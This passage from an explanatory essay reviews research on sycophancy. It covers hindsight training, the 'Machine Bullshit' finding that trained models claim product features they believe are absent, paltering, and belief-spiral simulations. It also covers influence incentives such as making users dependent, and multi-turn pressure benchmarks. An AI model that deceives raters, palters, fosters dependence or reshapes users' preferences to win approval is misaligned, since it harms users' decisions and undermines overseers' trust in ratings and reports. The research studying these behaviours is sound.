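| Hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a shopping assistant with almost perfect ratings but an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked what they needed. Satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

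These figures come from PPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. With DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback did less damage (−0.51), perhaps because the model had fewer chances to find claims that pleased the rater.

The last row of the table tests the theory's claim that the world model does not need to be very good. The assistant's own model predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but training with it still gave positive utility. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the world model do not depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no reason to encourage them.

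Hindsight training reduces the reward for persuasion, but a wrong prediction can still train the assistant to give bad advice. In these experiments the outcome was a simple fact, such as whether a television had 8K. To simulate the pasta seller's first year, a world model would have to predict how long her customers stay. If it also predicted a year, hindsight training would reward the assistant for endorsing her forecast. The rater in RLHS sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so the assistant's charm can still influence the rating somewhat.

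Liang and colleagues illustrate another gap in partial hindsight with a failed example. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost 950 dollars, and B had them and cost 770. C cost 584, but there was no information on whether its racks were adjustable. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended C. The one trained with hindsight said that only A qualified, and the customer bought A. Its racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, but the customer never learned that B would have saved 180 dollars. By the paper's measure, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81.

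So this kind of hindsight reveals false claims about the option a user chose much better than it reveals omissions about the alternatives. Ratings aligned more closely with utility under "oracle" hindsight, in which the rater receives the full information. Real users seldom get the full information. For example, someone who opens a restaurant on one street doesn't find out how it would have done on another.

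How far ahead the simulation must look depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison based on N steps of hindsight approaches one based on the whole future as N grows. The largest possible error is

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best r − worst r) / (1 − γ)

which is a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the most that could be at stake. If each step is a week and γ is 0.9, setting N to 10 leaves up to 31 percent of the total unseen. If γ is 0.99, so that a result a year away still counts for about 60 percent as much as one next week, it leaves up to 90 percent. The theorem supports looking further ahead, but a few weeks of simulated hindsight could miss most of a harm that builds up over years, such as a lost skill.

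Learning to describe televisions accurately seems to have made Llama-3-8B somewhat more truthful in general, but it did little to stop the model from following users' opinions. Liang and colleagues tested shopping-trained versions of the model on TrustLLM, a set of standard tests. One part measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. The average score on questions that test for invented facts improved more with hindsight training, from 0.44 to 0.50.

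### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated shoppers with 200 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person was given one shopping task. Half of them used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on partial hindsight.

Each participant saw a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision. The assistant gave prewritten replies. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

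| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users rated the two assistants equally at the end of the conversation, but once buyers knew what they had bought, the assistants' ratings differed by more than a point. A company relying on the earlier ratings would have judged the assistants equally good, or even chosen the one that left its users worse off on average.

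Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher ratings before the outcome also tended to get higher utility, but there was no significant relationship among those who used the other assistant. It makes sense that ratings are more informative when the assistant has told users the truth, because their expectations are then roughly right. Ratings therefore become less informative as training on them makes an assistant less truthful.

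Honesty also hardly reduced immediate approval of the hindsight-trained assistant. In Naveed and Fain's study, by contrast, people found an assistant that put accuracy first less satisfying to discuss policy with than every other version. One possible reason is that the shoppers had no opinion to defend. Learning that a television lacks 8K is a small disappointment, but being told you are wrong about the four-day week can feel like criticism.

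The study establishes its main point in a very simple case. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, worked from a requirement the researchers gave them, and neither paid for the product nor took it home. They gave the "long-term" rating moments after the first one, and it reflected a single indisputable fact that the researchers revealed. The prewritten replies came from ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per assistant in each. The statistical tests treat the participants as independent, so their tiny p-values (about 4 in 100 million for utility) give little indication of how the result would vary with ten different scenarios.

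The simulated raters did at least choose much as people did in this setting. In a separate check, 30 participants in each of ten scenarios chose between two shops' assistants, and the majority's choice matched the simulated rater's in every scenario. Buying decisions matched in 95 percent of cases. But choosing a television to a fixed specification is an easy test for a simulated person, so these results are weak evidence that simulated raters would resemble people when rating personal advice.

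The closest follow-up is *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from much of the same team and uses the same trained models, so it isn't an independent replication. It does show more clearly what training on immediate satisfaction had taught them. The researchers took the cheapest product in each shopping scenario and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the user wanted. They then recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it:

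| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually told shoppers that the cheapest product was what they wanted, whatever the description said. To test whether it had become confused about the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its beliefs. Its claims followed those beliefs much less closely than before training, and the researchers concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become confused about them.

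The same paper reports that paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became more harmful after training. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns while omitting its risks. Replies that contained paltering were associated with a drop of 0.49 in the shopper's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch paltering, but looking at the user's results might. The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims, because a language model identified the paltering and human annotators agreed with one another only slightly about which replies contained such tactics.

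### Asking again after two days

Outside an experiment, a user may learn whether the advice was good only later, from an email or a colleague, or may never learn. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reach people when they might have found out. They built BITE, a Chrome extension that asks people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then asks again when something related seems to have happened.

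Suppose a student asks ChatGPT where to go on a cheap summer trip. BITE sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping, homework or relationships, and opens a small window where she can rate the answer on qualities including relevance, accuracy and trust. Later she books a hotel and opens the confirmation in Gmail. BITE checks whether the email falls under the same topic and has wording similar to the conversation. If both are true, it shows her the original exchange, and she can say whether it influenced her decision and rate it again. BITE also requests permission to share her browsing history from the time in between.

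BITE measures resemblance by dividing the number of different words the two texts share by the number that appear in either. It prompts for a second rating only if the result is above 0.5. If a conversation contains 300 different words and an email contains 100, the score cannot exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. BITE can therefore miss a short confirmation that follows a long discussion. It can also match an email that uses the same vocabulary but is unrelated to the advice. In a separate test on 200 conversations, the model that sorted them by topic was right 77 percent of the time.

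Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The researchers report how many ratings went up or down:

| Quality | Went up | Went down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
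| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Many ratings stayed the same, but when people revised one, they usually rated the answer worse. Of the 40 revised trust ratings, 32 went down, and this was the only change that was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

The p-values look oddly large beside the counts. If 29 independent ratings had all moved in the same direction, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But these ratings came from eight people, and one person who had become more sceptical could account for many of them. The p-value for clarity, 0.068, is what the researchers' Wilcoxon test gives under a common approximation when four people all move the same way. This suggests that they compared participants rather than individual ratings. That would be the right choice, but it leaves very little data.

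Gebreegziabher and colleagues also tested five qualities. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23 percent of the time. A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, and 0.045 is well above that. They call their results exploratory.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, only for one of them to point out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had seemed useful, but needed YouTube to understand it and got less food than expected, although this conversation was not among those rated through BITE. Reassessment could also favour the assistant, as when one participant raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers for a school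 project.

These stories fit the theory, but the study can't show that outcomes caused the lower ratings. An email only suggests that something has happened, and 69 percent of the captured conversations concerned homework, where an email may reveal little about whether the help was good. The study also had no comparison group that rated answers again after two days without a related event. Ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, so some decline might have appeared anyway. The repeated surveys may also have made people more critical, and one participant said they had drawn attention to the chatbot's habit of affirming everything.

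The shoppers learned a definite outcome, but the task was artificial and the outcome came within minutes. BITE followed people's own questions for days but didn't check whether the advice had worked. A more convincing test would randomly assign people to different assistants for real decisions, wait until the results were known, and record them along with the second rating. The right delay depends on the decision. Two days is enough for a recipe, but the pasta seller's customers leave after three months, so she would still be delighted if surveyed two days after her launch.

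Much larger data from real use suggest something similar, though they compare different conversations rather than the same ones rated twice. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but there was no such drop where users had adopted false beliefs.

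Even when the outcome is plainly bad, a user may not blame the assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, participants rated the two chatbots similarly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, although they felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic one. One participant thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because their questions weren't open-ended. If the pasta seller's customers leave after three months, she may blame her recipes and still give the assistant five stars.

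## What changes when the assistant can change the user

So far, the user's beliefs have distorted a single rating. When she returns to the assistant, they also affect what she asks next. Suppose the pasta seller starts out half sure that customers will stay for a year. She expects 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35 euros from each of them. The assistant endorses her forecast, and by her next visit she is 90 percent sure and expects 71 euros, although her customers haven't changed. She now asks how many customers to sign up instead of whether the forecast is right. A correction would take away 71 euros of expected profit per customer instead of 35, so she would probably rate it lower than she would have the first time.

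### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

It is tempting to think that only a gullible person would get caught in this loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning. She is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot in rounds of four steps:

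1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
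4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, is the share of its replies that are sycophantic. The chatbot only supports whatever the user said last, so it doesn't favor either view.

In the first version, the user is naive and takes every reply to be impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it, which brings her odds to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

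Sixty percent of an impartial chatbot's replies support the truth, so the standard formula for such a random walk gives a (2/3)¹², or 0.8 percent, risk of a catastrophic spiral, even with unlimited time. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of the users became sure of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinions they happened to voice early on. Even at π = 10 percent, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people at every level, so fabrication alone does not explain the effect.

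Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the spirals but did not stop them. When the user voices the falsehood, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true headlines can find one that supports it in 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent of rounds. When she voices the truth, it reports evidence for the falsehood only if both headlines point that way, which happens 16 percent of the time. For an undecided user, these average 40 percent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if she gives the falsehood probability p, the share of misleading replies is 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p). Once p passes about 71 percent, most of what she hears supports the falsehood, even though all of it is true. An early run of three misleading replies is enough to take her past that point.

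Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She was much safer, but a fabricating sycophant still misled her significantly more often than an impartial chatbot did when π was between 10 and 50 percent. Above 50 percent the risk fell, because a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is easy to spot. A sycophant that kept to the facts was harder to detect and misled informed users more often than one that made things up.

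The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title covers two different results. In the first, a naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and up to half of such users end up badly wrong. In the second, an informed user makes no false assumption, and a general theorem about Bayesian updating limits how often she can be misled. Starting from even odds, she can reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most about 1 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she thought possible. The large effect therefore depends on people trusting the chatbot too much, so warnings are more useful than the title suggests. The small risk still matters, because hundreds of millions of people can use a product and real users are less careful than the informed one.

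The model also assumes that the user has no other sources of information and knows exactly how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and that the chatbot has no memory. The chatbot's level of sycophancy is fixed, so the model covers how agreement affects belief but not how ratings affect training. Chandra and colleagues chose their settings arbitrarily, though they report that other choices give the same pattern.

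Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the loop with equations from physics. They multiply how strongly the assistant echoes the user by how strongly the user responds to flattery. A user with no initial leaning tends to drift back towards indecision at a speed set by r. If the product is below 2r, she returns to indecision. Above 2r, indecision is unstable and she settles on one side. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and solving their equation shows that a product of 1.2 leaves her about 74 percent convinced and a product of 2 about 90 percent. Because the two quantities multiply, flattery can't trap someone who is indifferent to it, although an assistant that selects its evidence to suit her adds a second source of feedback. They assume the form of these equations and do not fit them to data.

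*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes. The results are consistent with the user and the chatbot influencing each other, but the strongest pathway ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, a pathway the models above omit.

### A longer horizon with a worse result

If agreement raises approval only in the short run, a developer might try rewarding total approval over many rounds. In an invented example, the assistant has three strategies with the pasta seller. It can always agree with her. It can correct her at once, which annoys her but leads to a better plan and happier visits afterwards. Or it can make her dependent by discouraging her from seeing her accountant and from trusting her own judgement, after which she is grateful for every answer.

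| Strategy | Total approval over T rounds | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | T | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct her at once | −0.5 + 1.2(T − 1) | −0.5 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Make her dependent | 0.2 + 1.5(T − 1) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 12.2 |

Agreeing scores highest over one round. If the assistant could only agree or correct, agreeing would still lead by 8 to 7.9 after eight rounds, and correcting would lead from the ninth. A developer who compared just those two strategies would reasonably conclude that a longer horizon had solved the problem. But when dependence is also available, it leads from the third round onwards. Extending the horizon further only increases its lead, because it earns 1.5 a round and correcting earns 1.2.

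A longer horizon helps when the user's later approval tracks benefit to her. That is true of the first two strategies, where the pasta seller is satisfied later because her plan is better, but not of the third, where the assistant has changed what satisfies her. The assistant can learn the third strategy without intending to, as long as it occasionally tries the behaviour in training and is rewarded for it.

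### Changing preferences and influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues provide a mathematical framework for such cases. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in sequence. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step. The aim is to choose actions that maximize the expected total reward.

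Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds θ, the person's cognitive state. This includes whatever affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person:

probability of (next s, next θ), given (s, θ, action)

Each version of the person, θ, has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be good by one version's standards and bad by another's. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by every version's standards. Someone must then decide whose standards count before the best action can be defined.

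Their simplest example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy material at −100. If he sees it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further material at 100. Suppose the developer adds up Bob's scores, using the preferences he has at each step. Over two steps, converting him totals −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the assistant does best by turning Bob into someone he would now hate to become.

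An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. The definition also includes good influence, such as teaching.

Researchers had given conflicting advice about the horizon. Some wanted to keep it short to prevent manipulation, while others had examples in which a short horizon caused it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of lengthening it:

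- More kinds of influence become possible, because some take many steps to carry out.
- Influence has more time to repay its initial cost, as it does with Bob from the third step.
- Delayed costs become visible. Clickbait pleases a reader today and erodes her trust later, so it is optimal over one step and a mistake over many.

The first two effects favour a short horizon and the third favours a long one. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for settings with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. A long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change if the person's average reward afterwards can exceed the best average available without it. In the dependence example, the average is 1.5 a round after the change and at most 1.2 without it. A very short horizon doesn't rule out manipulation either, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to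 manipulate simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

No choice of horizon removes the problem, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment that specify which version of the person judges each step. In the table, Derek is the person who wants to be a poet but would hate a poet's life.

| Notion | Who judges each step | How it fails |
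|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | It pays to make her easier to please, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step. |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown. It also pushes Derek into poetry. |
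| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping her improve further, and can still push Derek into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is, provided the assistant leaves her development unchanged | In most of the examples, the assistant may do nothing at all. |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is, one step ahead | It still rewards clickbait, and it weakens the assistant at anything that needs planning. |
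| Privileged reward | A version that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her into someone else. |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all. |

The last notion is their own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that version θ expects from policy π. A policy passes if EU_θ(π) is at least EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ. The developer then picks a passing policy that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The rule permits influence that every version welcomes, such as teaching someone a language she'll always be glad to speak. In Bob's case, the two versions disagree so completely that the assistant must leave him alone.

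Carroll and colleagues see ordinary RLHF as closest to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. It also resembles myopic reward when each response is rated separately. Either way, it is unsurprising that the trained model flatters the rater.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a ninth formula could avoid all these failures, because of a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100 and wishes the trainer would always give them. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any formula based only on the rewards and the possible changes must give the same answer in both cases.

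They accept that this argument relies on the model leaving out details. A fuller description could record that exercise is healthy and that the conspiracy theories are false, but they think nobody could collect every such detail in practice, particularly for an assistant that talks about everything. False beliefs are easier to deal with than other changes, though. If only a person's beliefs have changed, a designer could judge each step as she would with correct beliefs, which is roughly what Liang and colleagues' hindsight value attempts. That would help with the pasta seller's forecast but not with Derek, who could know all the facts in advance and still change his mind.

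These are small, constructed examples, and they assume that the designer knows every version of the person in advance. They prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Endorsement by the self the assistant shaped

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that developers should instead decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. It starts from research suggesting that people form preferences partly by acting, choosing and even being asked what they want. An assistant that interacts with someone for months will therefore affect their preferences, whatever its designers intend.

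They also divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The pasta seller may want reassurance tonight. Her goal is 500 subscribers, she thinks of herself as someone who finishes what she starts, and she values her family's security. Praise for the forecast reassures her but endangers her family's security, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which layer of preference it reflects.

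In their proposal, the system tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One of these is reflective endorsement. At the end of the period, time T, the designer takes the person's preferences as they then are, θ_T, and asks how much she would rather have had some readily available alternative. That dissatisfaction must stay below a set tolerance:

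D(what happened; θ_T) ≤ ε

This test works well when a correction stung the pasta seller at the time but he is later glad of it. It also passes the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about junk food, because by then she is content. As under final reward, the assistant has partly shaped the person who judges it at time T. Using endorsement as a limit somewhat reduces the incentive to do this, since the assistant gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. But if a rewarding policy would fail the test, the assistant can still pass by changing the person who applies it. In the Claude conversations, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

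Kanwal and Tran set other limits besides endorsement, which would catch some of these cases. One of them, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the change at each step. Alice's assistant might well exceed the cap, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone is already on course for addiction or violence.

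The cap also has a technical weakness because it compares average preferences. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a fully sycophantic chatbot drove half the users to one extreme and half to the other, leaving the average unchanged. If an assistant split people's preferences the same way, the cap could miss the change entirely.

Another limit, epistemic integrity, requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences never increases. It would rule out the sycophant that misleads with true headlines, provided someone could measure the user's beliefs and knew the truth. It would not protect Alice if the assistant described the risks correctly but taught her to care less about her health. Inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers, would not protect her either, because she is less conflicted once she has stopped caring. The remaining limit requires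 the assistant to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. That might protect Alice better than the others, but only if the assistant remains unsure when she says she is happy.

*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch without experiments. Kanwal and Tran present open research questions that involve value judgements: how to measure the layers, how large the tolerances should be and which baseline to use.

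### Who may overrule a present wish?

Suppose the pasta seller has heard about her trial customers and wants to launch anyway. She tells the assistant to stop mentioning how long customers stay and to help her write the advertisements. Any assistant that serves long-term interests has to decide how far to go along with her.

There is a strong case for doing what she asks. The money is hers, and she knows things the assistant can't, such as how much she would regret never having tried. The assistant's view of her long-term good is a prediction, made by a company's software, that nobody can check for months or years. If it may dismiss her wishes as short-sighted, it can dismiss her objections the same way, and she can't prove it wrong. Unlike a bossy friend, who is one voice among several, one company's assistant could press the same idea of a good life on hundreds of millions of people. *Positive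 Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them. It also asks who is accountable if a system that claims to promote well-being fails, or works badly for particular groups. Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants to push back more, agree that even coaching can become coercive.

One reply is that obedience isn't neutral. If ten weeks of agreement produced the pasta seller's confidence, an assistant that defers to it is largely deferring to its own earlier answers. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes the dilemma of how people can preserve real self-determination in relationships that keep reshaping what they want. On this view, protecting her autonomy means protecting the conditions under which she forms her wishes, and an assistant that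 always complies neglects those conditions. Carroll and colleagues add that influence persists even when it isn't modeled. These arguments give good reason to doubt that the assistant should always follow her present wish, but they don't give the company a better claim to decide.

Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose how much the assistant challenges her. The assistant would briefly explain each challenge by reference to her own goals and standards of evidence, and she could override it or switch to a milder setting. An assistant that reminds Alice of her request to refuse junk food is then applying her rule rather than its maker's. Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism. The override also brings back the original problem, because Alice would use it when she wants fast food. Without an override, her earlier request could bind her indefinitely,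 even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. A waiting period before the change took effect would be a compromise, though someone would still have to set its length.

Societies already shape preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education, public-health campaigns against smoking, and the rules of informed consent, which distinguish a patient's autonomous choice from one made under coercion or illness. Few people regard all of this as an intrusion. If it is legitimate to help someone out of an addiction she currently wants to keep, her present wishes cannot always take priority. However, teachers and doctors usually answer to parents, courts or licensing bodies, and they can see the people they deal with. The comparison supports intervention by an assistant only to the extent that someone can hold its maker similarly accountable.

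An agreeable assistant could fix much of what it gets wrong without overruling anyone. It can tell the pasta seller once, clearly, that her customers left after three months, and then write the advertisements. The decision is still hers, and she makes it with better information. Kanwal and Tran draw a similar line by applying epistemic integrity to factual errors and not to moral disagreements. But an assistant can still be paternalistic in choosing which facts to mention. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot misled people using only true headlines that suited their opinions, and an assistant could steer the pasta seller just as effectively with true facts selected for her own good. To leave the choice to her, it also has to mention that the bicycles will save her money.

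## How agreement builds up over a conversation and through memory

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model agreed at a fixed rate throughout each conversation, but real assistants can become more agreeable as a conversation continues. A language model's weights stay the same while someone talks to it, but its context grows. The context is the text the model reads before writing each reply, including the conversation so far and anything the software adds. Suppose the assistant corrects the pasta seller's forecast in week one and endorses it in week ten. Unless the change was due to chance, something in the context caused it, perhaps her repeated objections, notes the software saved about her, or the assistant's own earlier drafts.

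### Capitulation and justified revision

Any of these can also change an answer for the better. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an answer should move. Suppose the assistant estimates a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that customers stay for a year. The pasta seller then brings new data that is four times as likely if customers stay as if they leave. The odds become even, so the assistant should raise its estimate to 50 percent. Moving to 90 percent would defer too much to the seller, while staying at 20 percent would ignore the data.

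Her confidence might also be weak evidence, because people who feel sure of something are right slightly more often. If it multiplies the odds by 1.2, the assistant moves from 20 to 23 percent. Repeating herself nine more times should add nothing, since she is expressing the same confidence each time. An assistant that treated every repetition as new evidence would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and reach 61 percent through a series of small concessions.

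*BASIL* (2025) applies this standard by comparing how far a model's beliefs shift with how far the evidence justifies shifting them, so a tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The researchers found sycophantic shifts in several models across three kinds of uncertain task. But in ordinary conversation, nobody knows how much weight each remark deserves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats Bayes' rule as an ideal for judging a change of mind rather than a description of how models work.

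When testers know the right answers, they can measure how often a model abandons a right answer after a user objects (its cave rate) and how often it fixes a wrong one (its correction rate). They need both rates to tell whether the objections made the model less accurate overall. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and has a cave rate of 10 percent, it loses eight right answers. To break even, it has to correct eight of its 20 wrong answers, a correction rate of 40 percent.

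*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a model caves and how often it corrects itself. When models could not finish their reasoning, caving and self-correction behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When models could finish, the two became separate tendencies, and self-correction had the larger effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that the two behaviours also use partly overlapping components inside the model, so a developer who trains away caving may lose some of the useful updating. This matters for the tests below, because a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score if the simulated user is always wrong.

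### Twenty-five turns of pressure

Early multi-turn tests were short and followed a script. TRUTH DECAY (2025) used multiple-choice dialogues, and SYCON-Bench (2025) used five-turn, free-form conversations in which the user followed one of a few prewritten strategies. In both tests, the user did not respond closely to what the model had just said.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a language model playing a confidently mistaken user. The simulated user opens with a question that contains a false assumption, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The tested model replies, and a third model, the judge, scores from 0 to 4 how firmly the reply holds the correct position. The simulated user then reads the reply, picks one of 24 tactics and writes a one-sentence challenge. Twenty-three of the tactics are fallacies, such as appeals to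 popularity, and the other is plain disagreement. The simulated user must make a new argument every time and may never concede.

The conversation ends after 25 turns or when the model collapses, meaning that it asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. Agreeing with conditions attached, or quietly dropping the correction, lowers the score but doesn't count as a collapse.

Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. These are the shares of conversations in which four commercial models had collapsed:

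| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include questions that the model didn't answer correctly at the start. For these four models, that was only 2 to 8 questions in 100, so excluding them changes little. Excluding them matters much more for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model that Tang and colleagues also tested, which missed 37 questions at the start. Its collapse rate by turn 5 was 57 percent across all questions, but only 32 percent across those it first got right. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, avoids the problem by keeping only questions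 the model answers correctly before any pressure.

The rates are also cumulative because a run stops at the first collapse, so they cannot fall as conversations get longer. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of collapsing at each of 24 challenges would collapse in 71 percent of conversations, even if repeated challenges did not wear it down. The risk mostly declined as conversations went on. Of the false-fact conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed by turn 5, it collapsed in 27 percent by turn 10. In each later block of five turns, it collapsed in 11 to 17 percent of those remaining. Repeated challenges may still have worn the model down, but the effect could be hidden because the questions on which it was least firm would have dropped out early. Either way, a five-turn test misses many of the failures.

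The result depends heavily on the simulated user. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and the false facts, switching to SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts cut the collapse rate by turn 5 from 50 to 20 percent. Limiting the simulated user to four strategies cut it to 33 percent. Using a weaker model as the user made little difference by turn 5 but lowered the rate by turn 25 from 92 to 75 percent. The original percentages therefore apply to one very stubborn simulated user and don't measure how often a model gives way to people.

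Emotional appeals worked best. The judge's score dropped after 44 percent of them, compared with 20 to 26 percent of plain disagreements and appeals to logic or credibility. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

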